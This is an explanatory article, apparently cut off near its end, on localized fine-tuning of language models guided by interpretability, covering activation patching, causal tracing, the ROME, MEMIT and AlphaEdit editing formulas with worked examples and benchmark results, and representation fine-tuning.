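# Interpretability-guided localized fine-tuning compared with full-model updates

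## What a localized update is and how to judge one

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after its main training has ended. Developers fine-tune models to teach them a new field, correct facts or change how they behave towards users. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. A localized update uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to look for the parts of the model responsible for a fact or behaviour, then changes only those parts. The aim is to make a more precise change with less damage elsewhere.

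That hope depends on two claims: that confining an update to a small part of the model helps, and that choosing the part by causal analysis helps. Interpretability contributes only if the choice of part matters, since a confined update might work equally well anywhere in the model.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block, and each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the arithmetic, leaving out a normalization step:

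h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Each block only adds to this stream, so a researcher can replace one block's contribution with another value and observe how the later computation changes.

The attention block moves information between token positions. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and brings over a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate values are the block's neurons. Many researchers describe the MLP as a store of key-value associations, in which the first matrix detects a pattern (the key) and the second adds the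 associated information (the value) to the stream.

The components an update can target are layers, attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. *MechSparse* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) uses Ministral-8B, which has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, giving 1,152 heads and 36 MLP blocks to choose from.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

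In full fine-tuning, the developer runs the model on batches of examples and measures its error with a loss function. An optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly in a way that should lower the loss. After many such steps, the model has learned the task, but weights that served other purposes have changed too. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on science problems with worked reasoning. Scores on benchmarks outside the training data fell by 30 to 40 points across the range of sizes.

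LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W it adapts, so the model computes with W + BA. Each pair is called an adapter. An MLP matrix in Ministral-8B measures 4,096 by 12,288 and has about 50 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has about 131,000. LoRA restricts the form of the change but not its location. Ha Xuan and colleagues note that developers usually attach the same adapters in every layer, whatever the task. LoRA is a localized update only if the developer limits the adapters to chosen components.

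### The update as a formula

A localized update is ordinary training with one extra factor:

θ_next = θ − η · P_S · u

θ is the list of all the model's weights and θ_next the list after one training step. The vector u is the step that the optimizer proposes, with one entry per weight. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. S is the set of weights that may change, and P_S is a projection, here a square matrix with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which has a 1 for each weight in S and a 0 for each frozen weight. Take a model with four weights and a proposed step of (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3). If S contains the second and third weights, P_S · u is (0, −0.1, 0.4, 0). If S contains all four, the formula is full fine-tuning again. The same diagonal matrix appears in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025), with a number ρ that fixes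 what share of the weights may move.

The projection acts on u, the finished step, rather than on the gradient from which the optimizer computes it. With plain gradient descent, projecting the gradient would give the same result. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, the result can differ because Adam rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent history. A mask that switches single weights on and off mostly still works when applied to the gradient, because Adam's rescaling produces no step for a weight whose gradient is always zero. But some methods freeze directions in weight space, meaning fixed combinations of many weights, and Adam's rescaling mixes those directions up. In a model with half a billion parameters, Chavan and colleagues found that 69% of the final change still fell in directions they had meant to freeze when they projected only the gradient, and none did when they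 projected the finished step.

Many localized methods use a preservation loss in addition to the mask. This loss penalizes the new model for drifting from the old one on other data. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general objective as a loss on the target plus λ times the preservation loss. If the localized model trains with a preservation loss and the fully trained one does not, the comparison tests the effects of localization and the preservation loss together.

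### Choosing S by causal analysis

The basic tool is activation patching. An activation is the value a component produces on a given input. The researcher prepares a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs just enough to break it. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it again on the corrupted prompt, this time replacing one component's activation with its value from the clean run and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If this restores the right answer, that component carried information the answer depends on. Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted value into a clean run and measuring how much the behaviour degrades.

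Ha Xuan and colleagues score each component by dividing the amount its patch recovers by the amount lost to corruption. For example, if the log-probability of the right answer is −0.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and patching a head raises it to −2.0, the patch has recovered 1.5 of the 3.0 lost, so the head scores 0.5. They average these scores over many prompt pairs, rank the components, and take the weights of the highest-ranked ones as S.

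Causal tracing is the version that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* for facts. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at each layer and token.
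2. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens ("Space Needle"), with three times the spread that embeddings normally have. The model mostly loses the answer.
3. In the restored run the noise stays, but the researcher sets one hidden state, at one layer and one token, back to its clean value.

Writing P for the probability of the correct answer in each run, the two quantities of interest are

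total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Restoring the single state at layer 15, over the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. Restoring only the MLP outputs there recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for only the attention outputs. On this evidence, S should consist of MLP weights in the middle layers, where the editing methods ROME and MEMIT make their changes.

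When tracing the separate blocks, researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers together because a single layer's contribution is too small to show much, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. A re-analysis in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found the tracing pattern less stable than first reported. Many individual facts did not show the two distinct sites, one early and one late, that appear in the average. A layer may also stand out by chance, so *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another.

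Patching is slow, because every component needs its own runs. Ha Xuan and colleagues spent 78 minutes of GPU time scoring single components and another 22 on small groups. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus:

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · (gradient of the output score with respect to that activation)

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which holds for small changes but can fail for large ones. A refinement averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) make this refinement the recommended default in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis.

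Path patching is more fine-grained than ordinary patching because it replaces only what one component passes to one other component, leaving the first component's output to the rest of the network unchanged. It can show that a head matters only because a particular later head uses its output, which ordinary patching cannot show. Testing the connections one by one and discarding those with little effect leaves a circuit.

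The score of a set of components is not simply the sum of their individual scores. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a chain in which component u feeds v and v feeds the output. Patching either component alone restores the full change, so adding their scores counts the same effect twice. A set chosen by individual scores therefore needs to be tested as a whole.

A larger gap separates all of these procedures from training. Patching inserts a ready-made activation while the model runs, whereas an update has to produce that activation from new weights on every relevant input. Asiaee quantifies this gap when the activations come from a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. Under a smoothness condition on the loss, the locally trained model's loss exceeds the fully trained model's by at most a constant times the sum of two distances, one between the patched model and the fully trained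 model and the other between the locally trained model and the patched model. Causal analysis can reduce the first distance but doesn't guarantee that the second will be small, because that depends on what the chosen weights can learn. Later work on factual edits supports this concern, finding that tracing does not predict where an edit succeeds.

### What to measure after the update

The most obvious measure is whether the update makes the intended change. Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine (he was a physicist). An edit succeeds if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

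A model that succeeds on the trained sentence may only be repeating it, so a test also needs to measure generalization, meaning whether the change holds in paraphrases and in other formats, such as free writing. After one kind of edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, but when given a different opening, it wrote that Curie discovered radium.

Locality is the reverse check, that neighbouring facts stay as they were. In the Curie example a neighbour is the physicist Robert Millikan, whose field should not change. The neighbours have to be close ones. On an older test that used unrelated facts, Meng and colleagues found that every editing method scored between about 23 and 25%, with the unedited model at 24.2%. Nobody could have seen damage there. CounterFact's neighbours tell a different story, as these results for GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters,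 show:

| GPT-J | Target success (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours intact (%) | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 621.8 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 387.8 |
| The same, with a cap on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 622.8 |

The uncapped fine-tuning scored perfectly on its target, but it also broke nearly nine in ten of the neighbouring facts and made the model's writing repetitive, which lowered the fluency score. The cap protected the neighbouring facts, but about half of the paraphrases then failed. Both methods trained a single layer, so restricting the update to a small part of the model did not by itself limit the damage.

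The last of the four things to check is general ability, which fluency alone measures poorly. Chavan and colleagues average scores on five benchmarks covering graduate-level science, broad knowledge, school mathematics, programming and instruction following. These benchmarks catch losses that a test of neighbouring facts would miss. For example, their fully fine-tuned models often stopped producing code that compiles, or ignored the output format that a prompt asked for. Even a set of benchmarks can miss changes, however. In one of their experiments, a model trained on medical answers alone became more accurate in medicine, but its reasoning became much shorter.

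### The comparisons a fair test needs

Full fine-tuning is the practical alternative to a localized update, so it is the natural baseline. The comparison is fair only when both methods succeed about equally on the target. A model that learns little from an update usually forgets little too, so a localized update can seem to preserve other abilities merely because it failed on the target.

Even if a localized update clearly outperforms full fine-tuning, that does not show that interpretability helped. The localized update trains far fewer weights and uses causal analysis to choose them, and either difference could explain the result. The method of Chavan and colleagues restricts training without any causal analysis. It decomposes each weight matrix into directions ordered by strength, freezes the strongest 99% and trains only in the rest. It applies this rule to every matrix, regardless of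 what each component does. Models with 8 billion or more parameters stayed within about 1% of their original general ability and learned the science task better than with ordinary fine-tuning. If a team had chosen its weights by activation patching and reported the same improvement over full fine-tuning, a reader could not have told whether the patching contributed anything.

The remedy is a matched-budget control, an update of the same size in randomly chosen weights. The random choice should also resemble the causal one in its mix of layers and component types, because an MLP block has many more weights than an attention head and layers differ in what they can learn. Ha Xuan and colleagues limit how much of the budget one layer may take and reserve a share for each type of component. They also repeat the main training runs with three random seeds, since a single draw could be lucky or unlucky.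 Another useful control, included in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), is to train the complement, the modules that the analysis did not select. Barez and colleagues ask for the same kind of control one step earlier, when a researcher disables components to show that a behaviour needs them. Disabling a random set of the same size should harm the behaviour less.

Even with a matched budget, an experiment may not precisely test the choice of which components to train. In Ministral-8B, several attention heads share some of their weights, so Ha Xuan and colleagues had to attach adapters to a whole projection whenever the analysis picked any head in the group. Because the training was coarser than the scores for individual heads, it could lose fine distinctions between them.

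Randomly chosen weights are a weak baseline, however. Developers can already find active parts of a network quickly by measuring the average size of a component's activations, the size of its weights, or the size of its gradients on the task. Zhang and colleagues class activation size as correlational evidence, because a later layer may cancel a large activation before it reaches the output. In principle, causal selection should therefore do better, but it takes far longer. On the same GPU that took 100 minutes for patching, Ha Xuan and colleagues ranked components by activation size in 19 seconds and by weight size in 11. If patching beats random choice but only matches activation size, then the location of an update matters, but a developer can find a good location without causal analysis.

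## Editing facts by formula: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The best-known localized updates build directly on causal tracing, which pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) and AlphaEdit are model editing methods, which change specific facts in a trained model without retraining it. They work out what an MLP should output when it processes a given subject, then solve an equation for the weight change that produces this output, instead of training the chosen weights step by step.

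### The MLP as a linear memory

In symbols, the two steps of an MLP block are

k = σ(W_in · γ(h))

m = W · k

Here h is the block's input, γ a normalization, σ the nonlinear function and m the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. W is called the down-projection because k is longer than m, typically four times as long.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron as one key-value memory, in which the neuron detects a pattern and its column of W represents the words likely to follow. A block then has as many memories as neurons, and editing a fact would mean finding the right neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading, writing the block's output as a sum over neurons, each contributing its own vector in proportion to its activation.

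ROME rests on a different reading. Meng and colleagues treat the whole vector k as the key and the whole output m as the value, so that every fact uses many neurons and W stores all the pairs at once. If the keys were perpendicular vectors of length one, the matrix v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … would return every value exactly. But a layer processes far more keys than k has dimensions, so the keys overlap and W can only be a compromise. The best compromise minimizes the total squared error

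Σ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖²

With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, calculus gives the condition for the minimum:

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

ROME and MEMIT assume that pretraining has already brought W to this minimum. This is a modelling assumption, since nobody trains a language model on such pairs, but it lets the unknown values V cancel out of the final formulas.

### From causal tracing to a layer

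To test how restoring a state at the subject's last token has its effect, Meng and colleagues then repeated the tracing with the MLP outputs at that token held at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. The restored information in the early layers therefore had to pass through the MLPs that follow.

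From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its known properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact, so editing a single layer should be enough. They chose layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, at the centre of the MLP effect. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 5.

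ROME always uses the last token of the subject, but that token is not always the decisive one. In the traces for "Windows Media Player", "Windows" triggered the recall of Microsoft, and in those for "Mitsubishi Electric", "Electric" contributed little to the recall of Tokyo.

### ROME: the formula for one fact

Suppose an edit should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris".

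ROME finds the key k* by running the model on short texts that end with the subject and recording k at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. This vector depends on the preceding words, so ROME averages it over 20 random openings that the model generates, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. Without these openings, the overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

To find the value v*, the researcher replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector z and improves z by gradient descent for at most 20 steps, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The loss combines the negative log-probability of "Paris" after the prompt, averaged over the random openings, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty on any change in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a". This penalty should keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower while its city changes.

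The penalty sometimes fails. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft. The edited model then generated text stating that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

What remains is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old memory:

minimize ‖Ŵ K − V‖² subject to Ŵ k* = v*

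This is least squares with an equality constraint. The standard method introduces a vector of multipliers, L, one for each entry of the constraint, and sets the derivative to zero. Writing C for K Kᵀ, this gives

Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + L k*ᵀ

The old matrix satisfies W C = V Kᵀ by assumption. Subtracting that equation removes V:

(Ŵ − W) C = L k*ᵀ

so that

Ŵ = W + L (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k* and requiring the result to equal v* fixes L:

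L = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. It can change every entry of W, but those two vectors determine all the changes.

C is proportional to the uncentred covariance of the keys and describes which directions in key space are most common in ordinary text. Nobody can list the keys a model learned in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors collected at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. The scale of the estimate doesn't matter, because any constant factor cancels in the formula. Once C is computed, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

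The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

change in output = (v* − W k*) · (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The fraction is 1 for the edited key, k*, and 0 for a key that is perpendicular to k* after C⁻¹ rescales the directions. Keys similar to k* receive part of its change, so the edit mainly puts neighbouring facts at risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a memory has two-dimensional keys and values, and W is the identity matrix, so it returns every key unchanged. C is diag(4, 1), as if ordinary text had produced the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. The edit must make k* = (1, 1) return v* = (1, 3).

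1. The layer now returns W k* = (1, 1), so the gap is v* − W k* = (0, 2).
2. Dividing each entry of k* by the matching entry of C gives C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1).
3. The denominator is 0.25 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 1.25, so L = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).
4. The update L (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]].
5. The new matrix is [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]], and it returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 1), as required.

For comparison, setting C to the identity would remove the covariance's effect and give the update [[0, 0], [1, 1]], which also returns (1, 3) for the edited key.

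| Key | Times in ordinary text | Shift in output with C | Shift in output without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Using C cuts the damage to the common key by more than half but increases the damage to the rare one. The total squared error over the five stored keys falls from 5 to 3.2 (4 · 0.4² + 1.6²), the lowest possible for any matrix that satisfies the constraint.

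So the formula limits damage by shifting it to inputs that seldom occur in ordinary text. It can't remove the damage, because the edited key overlaps with both stored keys. It also protects knowledge according to how often its keys occur in Wikipedia, regardless of its importance, so a rarely mentioned fact with a key close to the edited one gets little protection. The formula minimizes the error in one layer's output, which may be a poor guide to how much the model's final answers change.

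### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the same group extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT drops the requirement that each new key return its value exactly, and minimizes the squared error over old and new pairs together:

Σ (old pairs) ‖Ŵ kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + Σ (new pairs) ‖Ŵ kᵢ − mᵢ‖²

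With the new keys in a matrix K₁ and their target values in M₁, and with the old W again at its own minimum, the change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W K₁

R collects the gaps for all the new facts. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, but here its scale matters. It equals λ times the average of k kᵀ over sampled text, where λ, typically 15,000, sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues raised λ, the model preserved neighbouring facts and fluency better, but the edits became less reliable. The overall score peaked when λ was around 10,000.

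*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, in which ROME treats memorization of the new fact as a hard constraint and MEMIT treats it as one more error to minimize. In the toy memory, with C₀ = diag(4, 1) and the same single edit, MEMIT's update is [[0, 0], [0.22, 0.89]], which is ROME's update multiplied by 5/9. This smaller update protects the old memories better, shifting the common key's output by only 0.22 and the rare key's by 0.89. However, it makes only part of the edit, so the edited key returns (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3).

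MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Tracing on 501 facts in GPT-J showed that a range of MLPs carried the effect, and the researchers chose layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a replacement for the whole hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. MEMIT then edits the MLPs in all six layers so that together they produce the difference between the old state and the new one.

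MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in order. It assigns layer 3 a target of one sixth of the difference and computes the layer's new weights with the formula above. This edit changes the inputs of every later layer, so MEMIT runs the model again, measures the remaining difference and assigns a fifth of it to layer 4. It continues until layer 8, which is assigned all that remains. MEMIT spreads the change across layers because smaller weight changes tend to do less harm.

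In ablation tests on GPT-J, editing more layers improved the edits and better protected neighbouring facts. Editing late MLP layers or attention blocks gave considerably worse results.

### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

MEMIT minimizes the sum of the errors on new and old facts, and the error on old facts grows with each batch of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the old facts from that sum and protects them with a projection instead.

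AlphaEdit represents the knowledge to preserve by a matrix of keys, K₀, which it estimates from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. If a weight change Δ satisfies Δ K₀ = 0, then (W + Δ) K₀ = W K₀, and the layer's output for those keys stays the same. Such changes lie in the null space of K₀, so they act only along directions that the preserved keys don't use.

To find these directions, Fang and colleagues decompose K₀ K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each one measures how strongly the preserved keys extend along it. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, place them side by side in a matrix Û and form the projection

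P = Û Ûᵀ

This P does for directions in key space what the projection P_S in the general formula does for single weights. AlphaEdit then looks for the change that minimizes

‖(W + Δ P) K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖Δ P‖² + ‖Δ P Kₚ‖²

The first term fits the new facts, whose target values are in V₁. The second keeps the change small, and the third protects facts from earlier batches, whose keys are in Kₚ. With R = V₁ − W K₁, the solution is

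Δ P = R K₁ᵀ P (Kₚ Kₚᵀ P + K₁ K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

When MEMIT edits in successive batches, its formula has K₀ K₀ᵀ where AlphaEdit's has I, and it has no P. Switching from MEMIT to AlphaEdit changes one line of code, and P only has to be computed once for each edited layer because it doesn't depend on the new facts.

In the toy memory both directions are in use, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could not make the edit. If ordinary text hardly ever used the second direction, with C = diag(4, 0.001), then P would be diag(0, 1) and the new matrix would be [[1, 0], [0, 2]]. The common key's output would stay the same. The edited key would return (1, 2), half of the intended change, because the size penalty counts as much as the fit in an example this small.

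The theorem covers only the keys in the sample, and with a cut-off of 0.01 it does so only approximately. A penalty discourages changes to facts from earlier edits but does not guarantee that they are preserved. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the protection depends on having located the subject's key correctly. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that the weights still grow over long runs of edits despite the size penalty.

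AlphaEdit edits layers chosen by causal tracing, as MEMIT does, but adds a projection that restricts the update to directions chosen using statistics on ordinary text rather than causal analysis. Fang and colleagues added the same projection to MEMIT and two other editors and report that it improved their editing scores by 28% on average. The location of the edits did not change, so the improvement came from restricting the update.

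### The two test sets

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as a reading-comprehension dataset. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, turned each type of relation, such as where a person studied, into questions written by crowd workers. For editing, each record has a question with its intended answer, a rephrased version of the question and an unrelated question. An edit succeeds if the intended answer becomes the model's first choice. This is the older test on which the unrelated questions hardly register any damage.

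Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. Its records come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the model assigns each false answer a low probability before the edit. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases and ten neighbours, such as other organizations based in Ankara, whose locations should not change. Researchers also use further prompts to generate free text about the university, so that they can check fluency and compare the wording with Wikipedia articles on things that really are in Glasgow.

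CounterFact only compares the new answer with the old one, so success is easier than on zsRE. Low scores can be misleading, because a badly damaged model that ranks the two answers at random will still score about 50% on the target, the paraphrases and the neighbours.

### The original results and their baselines

The table gives the main CounterFact results from the three original papers, in per cent.

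| Test | Method | Target success | Paraphrases | Neighbours intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time | Before any edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | The same, with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts | Before any edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | Fine-tuning of one layer with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
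| | ROME, repeated | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | Before any edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

ROME was the only method in its test that did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. On GPT-J it scored 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours. Knowledge Neurons, an earlier editor based on the view that one neuron stores one memory, raised target success in GPT-2 XL only from 22.2% to 28.7%. ROME's advantage was smaller on zsRE, where it reached 99.8% on the target, compared with 99.6% for plain fine-tuning, and did worse on paraphrases than editing networks trained on zsRE itself. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and capped fine-tuning after 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as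 more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not show up in the automatic fluency score.

These results are weak evidence about full fine-tuning, because no baseline in the ROME paper trained the whole model. Both fine-tuning baselines changed only the down-projection of one MLP. The researchers tried different layers on 50 facts and picked the one with the best scores. For the version with no limit on weight changes, this was layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. The other version trained layer 0 in both models and kept every weight within a fixed distance of its original value. Training used Adam and stopped early once the loss was low.

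*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) introduced the cap and tested it on BERT, an older kind of language model. With few facts to change, capped training of one well-chosen block sometimes beat capped training of all blocks, so restricting the update could help without any causal analysis. The best block depended on the set-up. For 32 facts, it was the last block when training started from a fine-tuned model, but the first when training started from the pretrained model.

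ROME differed from its baselines in more than the location of the edit. Fine-tuning learned only from the bare prompt, while ROME also used the random openings, the penalty that preserves the subject's identity and the statistics from 100,000 Wikipedia keys. Any of these could explain part of ROME's lead by improving generalization or protecting other facts. The original comparison can't separate their effects from that of the choice of layer, so later re-tests of the fine-tuning baseline affect how much credit ROME deserves.

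The MEMIT comparison has a similar weakness. Its fine-tuning baseline again trained only layer 21 of GPT-J, while MEMIT changed six layers. The baseline used weight decay (a gentler pull towards small weights) instead of the hard cap. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tuned the decay for 10,000 edits but chose not to try more than one layer, arguing that near-perfect target success showed one layer had enough capacity. Target success may show that one layer could store the facts, but not that it could store them without damage. The fine-tuned model's fluency score fell from 622 to 294, and it completely failed to write usable text, whereas MEMIT's score was 620.

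MEMIT also worked on true facts. On 10,000 zsRE questions it reached 96.7% on the target and 89.7% on paraphrases, compared with 69.6% and 64.8% for fine-tuning. In a smaller demonstration, using it to insert the constellations of 289 stars into GPT-J raised accuracy from 53% to 86%. MEMIT also worked in the larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, where 10,000 CounterFact edits gave 97.2% on the target and left 70.8% of neighbours intact. MEMIT took over seven hours to make 10,000 edits, while fine-tuning took about half an hour.

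ROME's scores in the row for 10,000 facts resemble those of a model choosing at random. ROME worked well up to about 10 edits and had begun to degrade by 32. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also steadily damages neighbouring facts when it makes edits one after another, though it forgets fewer of the earlier edits than ROME.

AlphaEdit's largest gains came in this sequential setting, especially on LLaMA3. On GPT-J, MEMIT already scored 98.6% on the target, and AlphaEdit mainly raised the share of intact neighbours, from 63.6% to 75.5%. The fine-tuning scores are hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on capped training for this baseline but don't mention it when describing the baselines. Even with the projection, the share of intact neighbours in LLaMA3 fell by more than 21 points. The theorem's guarantee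 covers the sampled keys, but the neighbours' keys presumably extend into directions that the sample hardly uses.

In 2026 Suresh and Hariharan repeated the test with the published code. For LLaMA3 they got 99.3% on the target, 93.4% on paraphrases and 69.0% on neighbours, close to the original figures, and the results for the other two models were equally close. They could not reproduce the fluency and consistency scores. The edited models often wrote incoherent text, and they could not establish whether a fault in the code or the editing itself caused this. In longer runs, the edits still worked at 2,000 facts but broke down by 5,000.

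Suresh and Hariharan also tried newer models. AlphaEdit reached 99.8% target success on Qwen2.5-3B, but only 45% on Gemma-2-2B and 49% on Phi-3, which had scored 46% before any edit. They suspect that it failed on Gemma-2 because that model normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the rest of the model doesn't receive the output that the formula computes. They suggest that Phi-3's merged weight matrices may prevent the code from locating the subject's key.

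## Training a small part: representation fine-tuning and selective adapters

Editing methods that calculate weight changes with a formula need a subject and a new answer. A developer who wants a model to reason better, or to stop repeating popular misconceptions, usually has only examples of good answers. Several methods therefore learn from examples by gradient descent, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but train only a few vectors, attention heads or layers. They differ mainly in how they choose which parts to train, and few use causal analysis to do so.

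### LoReFT: overwriting part of a hidden state

Representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, freezes all the model's weights and trains small functions that alter hidden states while the model runs. Its main version, LoReFT (Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT), replaces a hidden state h with

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

If h has d entries, R is an r × d matrix whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length one, with r much smaller than d. Rh gives the coordinates of h along these r directions, and the trained matrix W and vector b compute new coordinates, Wh + b. The bracket is the difference between the new and old coordinates, and Rᵀ turns that difference into a vector with d entries. Because R Rᵀ is the identity, adding this vector to h changes its coordinates along the r directions to exactly Wh + b and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

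Take a hidden state with two entries, h = (3, 2), and a single direction, R = (1, 0), with W = (1, 2) and b = −1.

1. The current coordinate is Rh = 3.
2. The new coordinate is Wh + b = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6.
3. The gap is 3, which Rᵀ turns into the vector (3, 0).
4. The new hidden state is (6, 2).

LoReFT has overwritten the first coordinate and left the second unchanged, although the second helped determine the new value through W. R does not have to point along an axis. With R = (0.6, 0.8), the same operation would change both entries of h but leave its coordinate along (0.8, −0.6) unchanged.

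The formula comes from causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network's internal steps match those of a simpler, understandable algorithm. Its basic tool, the interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching. A distributed interchange intervention replaces only the part of the hidden state that lies in a chosen subspace:

h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

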